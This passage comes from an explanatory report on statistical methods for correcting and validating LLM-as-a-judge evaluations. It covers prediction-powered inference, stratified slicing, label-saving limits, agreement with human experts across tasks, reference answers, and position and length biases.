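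The balance of good and bad answers in the calibration set affects the width too. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for choosing it:

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √(f/g)

If the judge in the example passed only 30% of outputs, the best calibration set would have about four bad answers for every good one. Evaluators don't know which answers are bad until people have read them, so Lee and colleagues start with about ten of each and use those to plan the rest.

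### Adding the average gap between people and the judge

Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, works for scores as well as for passes and fails. It doesn't need separate error rates. For an average, the estimate is

judge's average on many outputs + average of (human score − judge's score) on the calibration set

Suppose a judge's scores average 0.77 on 5,000 outputs. People and the judge both score another 100 outputs, drawn at random from the same source. The people's scores average 0.70 and the judge's average 0.80, so the judge scores 0.10 higher than people on average. Subtracting that difference from 0.77 gives a corrected estimate of 0.67. The correction works whatever makes the judge too generous, so it can remove even an error that every judge on a panel shares, which using a panel can't remove.

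The estimate is 0.67 rather than the 0.70 that people gave because the judge scored the calibration set 0.03 higher than the other outputs, which suggests that the calibration set happened to contain slightly better answers. This difference is only evidence if the judge's scores rise and fall with people's. If the judge's scores were random, the 0.03 would be noise, and using it would make the estimate worse.

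A weight, λ (lambda), therefore controls how much the judge counts:

estimate = human average on the calibration set + λ × (judge's average on the other outputs − judge's average on the calibration set)

When λ is 1, this is the basic method and gives 0.67. When λ is 0, it ignores the judge and gives 0.70. A λ of 0.5 gives 0.685. The value that makes the estimate most precise is

λ = covariance of human and judge scores / [(1 + n/N) × variance of judge scores]

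where n is the number of outputs with human labels and N is the number of others. The covariance measures whether the two sets of scores move together. For a judge that doesn't track people at all it is zero, and so is λ.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with the error-rate correction. The table applies the paper's formulas to the judge from the first example, assuming human labels for 200 randomly chosen outputs, 1,000 other judged outputs, and a true pass rate of 50%.

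| Method | Expected estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 60% | ±3.0 points |
| Human labels alone | 50% | ±6.9 |
| Error-rate correction | 50% | ±10.3 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 50% | ±6.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ (0.52) | 50% | ±5.7 |

With this judge, the error-rate correction is less precise than the 200 human labels alone. Lee and colleagues calculate that if a judge correctly grades 90% of good answers and 90% of bad ones, the correction is more precise than human labels alone only when the true pass rate is between about 17% and 83%, however many outputs the judge grades. If both accuracies are below about 85%, the correction is never more precise.

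Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference beats the error-rate correction in large samples whenever the calibration set and the other outputs come from the same source. That makes it the better default, although in the table even the best λ gives an estimate only modestly more precise than the human labels alone.

### Correcting each slice separately

A judge can be accurate on most outputs but badly wrong on one kind. Suppose the housing charity's chatbot mostly answers routine questions about repairs (slice A), and a fifth of its answers are about withholding rent (slice B).

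| | Share of outputs | Judge's average | Average gap, human − judge | Corrected average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slice A | 80% | 0.90 | −0.02 | 0.88 |
| Slice B | 20% | 0.85 | −0.35 | 0.50 |
| All outputs | 100% | 0.89 | −0.086 | 0.804 |

The corrected overall figure is 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.804. A single correction for all outputs would give the same result if the calibration set had exactly the same mix of questions, but it wouldn't show that only half of the answers about rent are acceptable. This is also hard to see from the judge's own scores, which differ by only 0.05 between the slices.

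Separate corrections also protect the overall estimate from an unlucky sample. If 30% of the calibration set happened to come from slice B, the single correction would be −0.119 and the estimate 0.771. Correcting each slice and weighting the results by each slice's known share of outputs avoids this error.

Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, developed this method and gave each slice its own λ, so that the judge counts for more where it tracks people well. They also show how to divide the human labels. For the most precise overall average, the number of labels in a slice should be proportional to

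slice's share of outputs × standard deviation of (human score − λ × judge's score) in that slice

Suppose λ is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.28 in slice A and 0.48 in slice B. Multiplying these by the slices' shares of the data, 80% and 20%, gives 0.224 and 0.096. Slice B should therefore get 30% of the labels, or 60 out of 200, rather than the 40 it would get based on size alone. Evaluators don't know these standard deviations before they collect labels, so Fisch and colleagues estimate them from the judge's confidence in its scores. A poor estimate widens the confidence interval but doesn't make it invalid.

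Even with 60 labels, the figure for slice B would be uncertain by about 12 points in either direction. If the charity cares about slice B itself, it should label 100 answers from each slice, which cuts the uncertainty to about 9 points. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) also spreads its experts' labels evenly, across the different scores its judge gave. Such a sample over-represents rare cases, so its plain average doesn't describe the judge's typical performance. To get the overall figure, evaluators have to weight each slice by its real share of all answers.

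Fisch and colleagues tested their method on three datasets, dividing each into ten slices by the judge's score. For the points where slicing helped most, the table shows how much narrower the intervals were than with human labels alone.

| Dataset | What people judged | Without slices | With slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seahorse | Whether a summary is faithful to its source | 10% | 20% |
| AttributedQA | Whether a document supports an answer | 20% | 30% |
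| Galaxy | Whether a galaxy is spiral | 25% | 35% |

On Seahorse, 300 human labels combined with the judge gave about the same precision as 600 human labels alone. That makes the interval about 29% narrower than with 300 human labels alone. The table shows only 20%, so the two results probably come from different sample sizes. The judges were language models fine-tuned for these tasks and, for the galaxies, an image classifier.

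Slicing by the judge's score is convenient because every output has one, but the charity would need to slice by topic to learn that the chatbot is bad at questions about rent. Evaluators should choose the slices before looking at the labels. They should also avoid making too many, since the guarantees behind the intervals depend on having a reasonable number of labels in each slice.

### How many labels can a judge save?

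The saving depends on ρ², the square of the correlation between human and judge scores. With n human labels out of N outputs that the judge has graded, the combined estimate is about as precise as this many human labels would be on their own:

equivalent human labels = n / [1 − ρ² (1 − n/N)]

As the number of judged outputs grows, the effective sample size approaches a limit of n / (1 − ρ²), where n is the number of human labels and ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human labels. If ρ² is 0.5, for example, combining 100 human labels with the judge's scores can never give a more precise estimate than 200 human labels alone, even if the judge grades a million outputs.

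Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no unbiased method that treats all outputs alike can beat this limit for pass/fail grading. They also prove that ρ² is at most 0.5 when the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the evaluated model's answers, so such a judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and a judge gives the right verdict on 90 of them. At best, the judge rejects all ten wrong answers and also rejects ten correct ones. Half of its rejections are then false alarms, ρ² is 0.44, and each human label combined with the judge's scores is worth at most 1.8 labels used alone. A judge that accepts every answer would also be right on 90, but it wouldn't reduce the number of human labels needed.

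High agreement doesn't guarantee a correct ranking either. A judge with 90% raw agreement can overstate one model's pass rate by up to 10 points and understate another's by the same amount. Without a correction, the judge is certain to rank the two models correctly only if their true pass rates differ by more than 20 points.

Dorner and colleagues then measured the limit on real data. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they used the judge's answers in place of the answer key. The possible saving in labels stayed below a factor of two, except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It also stayed below two for GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench, though it came close for some models. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a pass or fail increased the saving slightly.

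The models are old, but the proof doesn't depend on them. The factor-of-two limit no longer applies if the judge is right far more often than the model it grades. This may happen when judging is easier than answering, such as when the judge can check an answer against an expert's reference or developers have enough data to train a specialised judge. Slices can also avoid this limit, but in Dorner and colleagues' tests they rarely saved more than half of the labels compared with human labels divided into the same slices.

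A weak judge reduces the need for human labels much less. *The RAT* (von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues, 2026) measured how often systems that search for documents before answering a question behaved properly, which meant answering correctly when the search had found the right documents and declining to answer when it hadn't. With 200 human-labelled questions, the 95% interval for one system was 0.094 wide. Adding 500 questions graded only by GPT-4o mini narrowed it to 0.084, and adding 5,000 narrowed it to 0.080.

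Since the width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, those 5,000 judged questions narrowed it about as much as 75 more human labels would have, and most of that narrowing came from the first 500 questions. The average error of the estimate hardly changed. GPT-4o mini was a poor judge here, accepting 43% of this system's wrong answers. A newer model might have done much better.

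### Deciding how many labels to collect

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes a two-stage design that uses human labels in the final estimate. The judge rates every output, and people rate a random subsample whose size the evaluator calculates in advance. Many teams instead collect human labels only to show that the judge agrees with people, then report the judge's scores alone.

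Kim's calculation starts from the number of human labels the study would need without a judge. Suppose it would need 200, and earlier data put ρ² at 0.7. If the judge rates 2,000 outputs, people need to rate only 65. Having the judge rate more outputs can't bring that number below 200 × (1 − 0.7) = 60. When ρ² is 0.1 and a study would need 100 labels without a judge, doubling the judged outputs from 200 to 400 reduces the human labels needed only from 95 to 92.

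The design can also give more human labels to slices where the judge is less reliable. In Kim's example, two slices have 500 outputs each, with a ρ² of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. The plan with the fewest labels uses 33 in the first and 61 in the second, 94 in total. Rating the same share of both would take about 101 by the same formula. The reduction is at most 12.9% in the cases Kim examined, so uneven allocation alone is seldom a strong reason to use slices. Slices are more useful for showing where a system fails and for correcting biases that differ between them.

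All of this relies on a good estimate of ρ². If a pilot study overestimates it, the team will collect too few labels and get a wider interval than planned.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, used simulations to derive rules of thumb from the theory. A judge becomes worth using at a ρ² of about 0.4, where adding its scores to the human labels makes the estimate about as precise as one and a half times as many human labels would alone. Below 0.2, the evaluator might as well use only the human labels. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each system tested and considers fewer than 15 too few for any correction.

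People must also label a random sample of outputs, not the ones that look interesting or easy. Nobody should have used the sampled outputs to improve the judge, because its errors on them would then be smaller than on other outputs, and the correction would be too small.

A judge's scores need correction even when its agreement with people looks excellent. In one of Arawjo's simulated settings, a judge agreed with people at a kappa of 0.81. Tests on its raw scores still found a difference between two equally good systems about 37% of the time, instead of the expected 5%.

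A corrected average can also be accurate when the judge has contributed almost nothing. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) adjusted judges' scores to match workers' ratings, which cut the error in the average to 0.003 or less, but giving every response the same score did about as well. The best judge explained only 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings. By Dorner and colleagues' formula, that would reduce the number of human labels needed by less than a tenth. Reporting ρ² next to the corrected average would show how much the judge contributed.

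### When the calibration set no longer resembles the outputs

These corrections assume that the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on the calibration set as on everything else. Sometimes only the share of good answers changes. Suppose the judge from the first example still passes 30% of bad answers and fails 10% of good ones, but 75% of the calibration answers were good and only 50% of the new ones are. On the calibration set, false passes and false fails cancelled out, making the average gap zero, so prediction-powered inference would leave the judge's new score at 60%. The error-rate correction would give the right answer, 50%, because it relies on the two error rates, which haven't changed.

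*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) found the same trade-off with a different method, which converts judge scores into predicted human scores. This method was more precise than the error-rate correction when the calibration set and test data had matching pass rates. When the calibration set's pass rate was 30% or 70% and didn't match, the conversion method was off by 0.14, while the error-rate correction stayed within 0.007 on average. A team that can't control the mix of its calibration set can therefore reasonably use the error-rate correction, provided the judge is good enough to keep the formula stable.

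But a judge's error rates may change when it grades a different model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies what happens when evaluators measure a judge's error rates on one model's answers and reuse them for another's. The table shows the denominator of the correction formula, 1 − false-pass rate − false-fail rate, for two judges grading answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. A perfect judge would score 1, and a judge that guesses at random would score 0.

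| Subject and judge | Gemma 3 12B's answers | Qwen 2.5 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both judges were much better at grading Qwen's answers than Gemma's. The formula divides any error in the judge's expected pass rate by the number in the table, so at 0.09 an error of one point becomes about 11 points in the result. Fiedler reports a case in which a shared correction ranked the better model below the worse one with high confidence. In simulations with a poor judge, sharing the correction could be worse than not correcting.

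Fiedler therefore advises measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model before using the same correction for all of them. If the rates clearly differ, the correction shouldn't be shared, but if no difference shows up, there may be too few labels to detect one. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and can let them vary between slices.

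Arawjo gives an invented but realistic example of why both versions of a system need labels. A student changes a chatbot's instructions to make its feedback shorter and plainer, and a judge scores 60 pairs of old and new answers, each answer out of 25. The judge gives longer answers higher scores, so the new version scores 0.08 points lower than the old one. After people label 15 of the pairs, the corrected result is an improvement of 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. If the student had labelled only the old version's answers and applied the same correction to both versions, the correction would have cancelled out and the result would still have shown no improvement.

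A team can handle a change in the mix of questions more easily if it has already divided them into slices. Suppose questions about withholding rent grow from 20% to 40% of the housing chatbot's work. The judge's average falls only slightly, from 0.89 to 0.88, and the old overall correction of −0.086 would give an estimate of 0.794. Correcting each slice separately and weighting by the new shares gives 0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.728. This estimate assumes that the gaps within the slices are still −0.02 and −0.35. The charity can check that only by having its advisers label a fresh random sample from each slice.

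## On which tasks do LLM judges agree with people?

The number of human labels a judge can save depends on how closely it agrees with people, and that agreement varies greatly from task to task. Norman and colleagues ran 21 judges on three benchmarks in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, the judges had to predict which answer people preferred. On JudgeBench, they had to pick the objectively correct answer, for example in mathematics or coding. RewardBench pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one. The table gives kappa for six of the judges.

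| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.83 |

The judges' kappas were close together on MT-Bench but ranged from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench. Gemini 3.1 Pro was first or second on all three benchmarks, but Llama 3.3 70B fell from fifth on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench, and MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to fifth. A team that needs a judge for mathematics therefore can't rely on a ranking based on people's preferences.

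On JudgeBench, kappa rose from 0.31 with GPT-4o to 0.49 with GPT-4.1 and 0.61 with GPT-5.4, but on MT-Bench it stayed at about 0.45. Newer models are better at working out which answer is right, but this helps little in predicting which of two acceptable answers a person will prefer. MT-Bench's human raters also often disagreed with each other, which limits how closely any judge can match them.

On MT-Bench, kappa was 34 to 41 points lower than raw agreement, and chance agreement explains only a small part of that gap. If chance agreement is about one third, as Norman and colleagues put it, 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78, but they report 0.48. A difference in how ties were treated is the likelier cause, so the gap doesn't mean that the judges were mostly guessing.

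Harder questions also made weaker judges more sensitive to the order of the answers. GPT-4o mini changed its verdict on 13% of the MT-Bench pairs and 38% of the JudgeBench pairs when the two answers were swapped. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed theirs less often on JudgeBench. Qwen 3 8B, one of the two highly repeatable judges with a strong position bias, had the third-lowest kappa on JudgeBench. No judge noticeably favored longer answers with the one prompt tested. The researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so some judges might do better on JudgeBench in normal use.

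### The task, the quality and the rater

Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) covered more kinds of task in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*. They combined 20 existing datasets into JUDGE-BENCH, which has over 70,000 items with human labels, and gave 11 models the human raters' instructions where available. The models are old now, so the results are better evidence about which tasks are hard than about how well current judges do. The table shows some results for GPT-4o, the best of the 11 on average. The last column shows how well one person's ratings matched the group's, where several people had rated each item.

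| What people judged | Measure | GPT-4o | One person and the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on school mathematics | Correlation | 0.82 | – |
| Recipes | Correlation | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Factual consistency of summaries | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| English-to-German translations from 2020 | Correlation | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Replies in conversations about set topics | Correlation | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | Kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |

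Agreement depends on the task even when people are judging the same sort of thing. In the four datasets with human ratings of step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's correlation with people was 0.82 for school mathematics, 0.57 for both reading comprehension and common-sense questions, and 0.49 for deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

Agreement also depends on which quality is being judged. All the models did poorly at predicting how engaging people found a text. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 were best at judging whether a sentence was acceptable and whether a text was wordy, but two open models from Mistral were better at judging coherence and consistency. A single judge may therefore not be the best choice for every criterion in a rubric.

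Agreement was lowest on safety. Some models refused to give a verdict, and the researchers replaced the missing verdicts with random labels. That would pull kappa towards 0, but it doesn't explain why GPT-4o's kappa was clearly negative.

Every model's graded scores correlated better with lay raters than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that lay raters and LLMs both respond to surface features, but they call this speculative. The experts and lay people mostly rated different datasets, so the experts may have had harder material. On one set of safety conversations labeled by both groups, GPT-4o agreed about equally poorly with each (−0.20 for experts and −0.22 for crowd workers).

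### Health and professional work

It is fairer to compare experts and lay people on the same answers. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) did this with ten dietitians, ten clinical psychologists and ten lay people for each field. Each person compared GPT-4o's answers to 25 questions with those of the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, and GPT-4 was the LLM judge.

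| | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and experts | 64% | 60% |
| Judge told to act as an expert, and experts | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| Judge and lay people | 80% | 80% |

The judge was not much better at predicting the experts' choices than a coin toss, which would agree with people about half the time. It agreed with lay people far more often on the same questions. The written explanations suggest why it differed from the experts. The judge often treated more detailed answers as clearer, while the psychologists worried that too much information could overwhelm a client. It also overlooked advice that the experts considered harmful, such as a diagnosis based on a few vague symptoms.

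Telling the judge to act as an expert raised agreement by four percentage points in each field, equivalent to agreeing on one more question out of 25. These figures are dated because GPT-4 is several generations old, but they show that high agreement with lay people doesn't establish that a judge agrees with experts.

Later healthcare studies report higher agreement on many tasks. In the 13 studies that *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* compares by raw agreement, judges matched experts on 66% to 96% of items, with a median of 83%. The highest figure came from a panel of four models that scored multiple-choice questions based on clinical guidelines. Agreement was 89% for checking individual facts in accounts of hospital stays and 73% for rating mental-health counselling. The lowest figure came from GPT-5.2, which sorted links between medical terms into four categories.

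LLM judges seem to agree with people most on narrow questions with explicit criteria. But the studies used different models, scales and experts, so they give only a rough ranking of tasks. Small changes to the material can also lower agreement. One judge's kappa fell from 0.78 to 0.24 when researchers altered the medical concepts it was checking.

The way a study combines the experts' votes can affect agreement even more than the task does. The judge that matched at least one expert on 83% of items matched the majority on only 51%. The first figure would be average for this group of studies, and the second would be far below all of them. If three experts split two to one on a pass-or-fail question, any verdict will match at least one of them, so agreement with the majority is the more demanding test. Neither measure shows how divided the experts were.

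Agreement is also modest for professional work outside healthcare. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on tasks from 44 occupations, such as producing a spreadsheet or a legal document. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average. Because an expert needs over an hour to compare two finished pieces of work, OpenAI trained a judge on such comparisons. The judge agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

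Both figures are low, though they are only five points apart. If one piece of work is always truly better and the experts' mistakes are independent, two experts who are each right with probability a agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². For this to equal 71%, each must be right about 82% of the time. By the same reasoning, a judge that agrees with such an expert 66% of the time is right about 75% of the time. A perfect judge would agree with each expert 82% of the time, so a judge could exceed the experts' 71% agreement with each other. The calculation ignores ties, and it doesn't apply where the experts have different tastes.

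Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts and don't consider the judge a full substitute for them. When Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2026) presented *GDPval* at a conference, in the abstract they again offered the public grading service but gave no new agreement figure.

### Mathematical proofs and creative writing

The results on school mathematics are encouraging but a weak guide to how well LLM judges grade proofs. Even Command R+, one of the weaker models in JUDGE-BENCH, reached a correlation of 0.68 with people on school-level reasoning. GPT-4o's kappa averaged 0.59 on two yes-or-no questions about the same kind of reasoning, but it was far higher on one question than on the other.

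A judge can usually check a school problem by its final number, but a proof has no such number, and one invalid step can make the whole argument fail. Even when there is a final answer, it can be right though the reasoning is bad. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, reviewed GPT-4's reference answers to the 40 mathematics and reasoning questions in MT-Bench and found that 15 were either wrong or reached the right answer through invalid reasoning. A test of judges on proofs would need labels from mathematicians who had checked each step.

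Creative writing looks harder, because judges predicted ratings of how engaging a text is less well than ratings of most other qualities. Disagreement between people only partly explains this. On replies in casual conversations, one person's ratings correlated with the group's at 0.61, while GPT-4o's correlated at only 0.22. These figures are averages over four qualities of short replies, though, and a novelist or editor might look for other things in a story. JudgeBench includes some creative writing, but its labels record whether an answer is correct, so a high score doesn't show that a judge can assess literary quality. None of these results compares judges with professional writers on whole stories, so anyone using a judge for fiction should first test it against editors' labels.

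### Can the judge answer the question itself?

Krumdick and colleagues also tested one explanation for these differences, that a judge grades badly when it can't answer the question itself. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions, such as how to account for a lease, and full solutions to them. The researchers added the 40 MT-Bench questions with corrected solutions and collected answers to all 200 from six models. Three people marked each answer as correct or incorrect, and the researchers left out the 14% of cases without a clear verdict.

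The models then served as judges, except the smallest, which couldn't reliably follow the required format. Since the experts had already marked each model's own answers, the researchers knew which questions each judge could answer correctly. The table shows GPT-4o's kappa with the experts when it chose the correct answer from a pair and when it graded a single answer.

| Reference given to GPT-4o | Pairs, questions it got right | Pairs, questions it got wrong | One answer, questions it got right | One answer, questions it got wrong |
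|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| An expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

Without a reference answer, GPT-4o agreed with people much less on the questions it had got wrong than on those it had got right. Giving it an expert's answer restored most or all of the lost agreement on those questions, so missing knowledge is a more likely cause than the questions being harder to grade. The other four judges also did worse without a reference on the questions they had got wrong.

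All the judges were 2024 models, and newer models can answer many more questions, so the problem should shrink on any fixed set of questions, as the rise in JudgeBench scores suggests. But evaluators often want to test new systems on questions that no model can yet answer reliably, and a judge without a reference answer is least trustworthy on these questions.

### When a reference answer helps

The small model Qwen 2.5 7B could grade better with an expert's reference answer than GPT-4o could without one. The correctness of the reference matters most. The next table shows the five judges' average kappa on only the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly.

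| Reference | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Written by an expert | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and checked by people | 0.61 |
| Taken from an unrelated question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| An expert's answer, edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

A wrong reference was far worse than none, because it led judges to reject correct answers. Judges occasionally identified the mistake and overrode the reference, but evaluators can't count on that. A reference written by a model and checked by a person worked nearly as well as one written by an expert. That could save a lot of work, since each finance question and its solution took about an hour to write, clean and check.

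References help people agree too. The two people who checked the judge in *Beyond Case Law* had no special legal training, but they had the official answer and the relevant documents for every question. Their kappa with each other was 0.88.

All these questions have one correct answer, but a news article can have many good summaries, and a good summary may differ from the reference because it covers other points. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) asked judges to find errors in summaries. When a judge was given the original article, more of the errors it reported were real. Also giving it a correct reference summary undid 82% of that improvement. Giving it the reference without the article was no better than giving it only the summary to check.

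Giving judges the article itself helped much more. On LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark for checking claims against source documents, the researchers measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty claims a judge flags and the share of sound claims it leaves alone. Guessing scores 0.5. Three judges scored 0.57 to 0.59 without the source and 0.78 to 0.80 with it. Their scores were close even though the most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. When given only the most relevant 11% of the source, judges found almost as many errors as they did with the whole text.

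In one example, a chatbot said it couldn't tell from the passages it had found how much adding a second floor to a house would cost. The judge found nothing wrong with this reply until it received the passages, one of which gave a price per square foot. The human annotators had marked the reply as an error because they could compare it with the passages. Before concluding that a judge disagrees with people, an evaluator should check that both have seen the same material. Kumar and colleagues work for Hosho, an AI company, but they openly report that only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the targets they had set in advance.

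### Fine scales, close calls and divided experts

The evidence for other explanations is weaker because it mostly compares datasets that differ in several ways at once. One possible explanation is that a finer scale gives a judge more ways to miss the exact human score. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the best LLM judge in one comparison matched the human score exactly on only 29.8% of the items from ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by English learners. But the comparison figure for human raters was 51.4%, so the scale can't explain all of the judge's misses. Even so, exact agreement on an essay scale shouldn't be compared with agreement on pass-or-fail verdicts.

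Zheng and colleagues found on MT-Bench that outputs of similar quality are harder to tell apart. This also helps explain why GPT-4o did better on pairs in the finance study, where every pair had one correct and one incorrect answer. JUDGE-BENCH may provide another example, since GPT-4o's correlation with people on English-to-German translation was 0.63 for the 2020 competition but 0.22 for the 2023 one. Translation systems had improved by then, which may have left smaller differences to detect, but the texts had also changed.

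Judges that grade outputs one at a time can miss small differences between them. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on answers to 5,000 prompts, without reference answers. Most answers looked good on their own, so the scores clustered near the top of the scale. The scores also changed from run to run.

A misleading appearance can reduce an LLM judge's agreement with people more than a small difference in quality does. JUDGE-BENCH includes ordinary pairs of answers to an instruction and pairs designed to make the worse answer look better. GPT-4o's agreement with people, measured by kappa, was 0.84 on the ordinary pairs and 0.58 on the misleading ones. For Mixtral 8x7B, a smaller model, kappa fell from 0.54 to 0.06.

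An LLM judge can't agree with every expert when the experts disagree with each other. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes an answer from the Thai bar exam that three human examiners scored 1, 7 and 8. Three LLM judges gave it 5.5, 5.5 and 6. The examiner who gave it 1 objected that it left out the decisive section of the law. At least two of the LLM judges noticed the same omission but still considered the reasoning acceptable, so the disagreement was over how many points to deduct for it.

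No examiner gave a score between 2 and 6, although their average was 5.3. The LLM judges scored very close to that average, but until the examiners decide how serious the omission is, this is weak evidence that the judges graded the answer correctly.

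## Which errors do LLM judges share, and does adding judges remove them?

The three LLM judges that graded the Thai bar exam answer gave it nearly the same score, but this doesn't show that the score was right, because judges also agree when they make the same mistake. A panel can cancel some of the error when its judges have opposite biases, such as when one favours the first answer it sees and another favours the second. If every judge overlooks the same wrong dose, combining their verdicts won't correct the mistake.

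### Order and length

Answer order affects some leading models less than it affected GPT-4 in 2023, but this position bias still varies widely. The 21 newer judges that Norman and colleagues tested departed from an even split between positions by 0.2 to 19 percentage points.

The direction of position bias can change even for a single model. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o mini usually preferred the answer shown first, on 21 of 29 questions. When it compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), order affected its verdict on 329 pairs, and on 273 of those it chose whichever summary was shown second. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a much stronger preference for the second summary, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash had hardly any preference. A team therefore has to measure position bias on its own task.

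Showing each pair in both orders cancels a constant preference for one position, but it can turn many verdicts into ties. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with judges from four families of open models from 2024. The judges picked a different winner after the swap 55% of the time. Each of those pairs then counts as a tie, even if the judge had a slight preference based on quality.

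Order also affects rubric grading. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that using one fixed order instead of balancing several changed the top-ranked answer in 21% to 38% of cases, even for the least biased judge.

Length bias is a preference for longer answers that are no better. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdicts (below 0.011), and contrasted this with much larger effects reported in 2023. But they did not hold quality constant, so a bias could be hidden if the longer answers were slightly worse. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight current models ranked each other's answers to medical questions. Answers twice as long ranked, on average, 1.31 places higher out of eight. This result doesn't isolate length bias either, because longer answers may be more complete, and completeness was one of the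 grading criteria.

Adding harmless filler to an answer is a better test of length bias, since it changes the length and little else. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found that the bias towards padded answers was 0.55 for Qwen3 1.7B, a very small judge, and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. Length bias seems weaker in stronger judges, but it hasn't disappeared.

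### RAND's tests of small edits

RAND's Judge Reliability Harness, released in March 2026, is a free tool that edits outputs and checks whether a judge responds correctly. The score should stay the same after edits that keep the meaning, such as adding blank lines or paraphrasing, and the verdict should change after edits that reverse the meaning.

In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges on four benchmarks. The table covers three of them: student essays scored from 1 to 6 (Persuade), responses to harmful requests (HarmBench) and responses to requests that threaten public safety (FORTRESS). It shows how often the judges gave the expected score, averaged over all four.

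| Edit | Persuade | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra blank lines, spaces or indentation (three tests) | 35–53% | 50–62% | 73–83% |
| Paraphrase | 60% | 72% | 58% |
| Longer version | 43% | 77% | 65% |
| Shorter version | 48% | – | 73% |
| Meaning reversed | – | 63% | 50% |
| No edit, judged repeatedly | 38% | 68% | 83% |

Formatting changes did more harm than paraphrasing on Persuade and HarmBench, but less on FORTRESS. Based on this, Dev and colleagues suggest that typos may disrupt judges more than changes in meaning do, but none of their formatting tests included typos.

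The essay results also make it doubtful that formatting was the cause. The judges did about as badly on unedited essays as on reformatted ones. They also did 22 points better on paraphrased essays than on unedited ones, which is hard to explain except by chance or a problem with the test. Most tests used only about ten samples per benchmark, so a single essay could move a judge's result by ten points.

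The failures on reversed meanings may matter more. On FORTRESS, the judges gave the expected verdict only half the time after an edit that reversed the meaning, which is no better than guessing between yes and no.

No judge was consistently robust. Llama 4 Maverick, the cheapest, had the best average on HarmBench and FORTRESS. Gemini 2.5 Pro was narrowly ahead on the essays but came last on FORTRESS.

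The fourth benchmark, AgentHarm, used records of AI agents at work. The researchers edited 16 records to break the rubric's rules and 16 to follow them. Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet 4.5 for this test, caught 11 of the 16 violations and cleared 15 of the 16 compliant records. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 14 and cleared 12. Both judged 81% of the records correctly, but Claude was too lenient and Gemini slightly too strict.

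### Preference for a judge's own model or family

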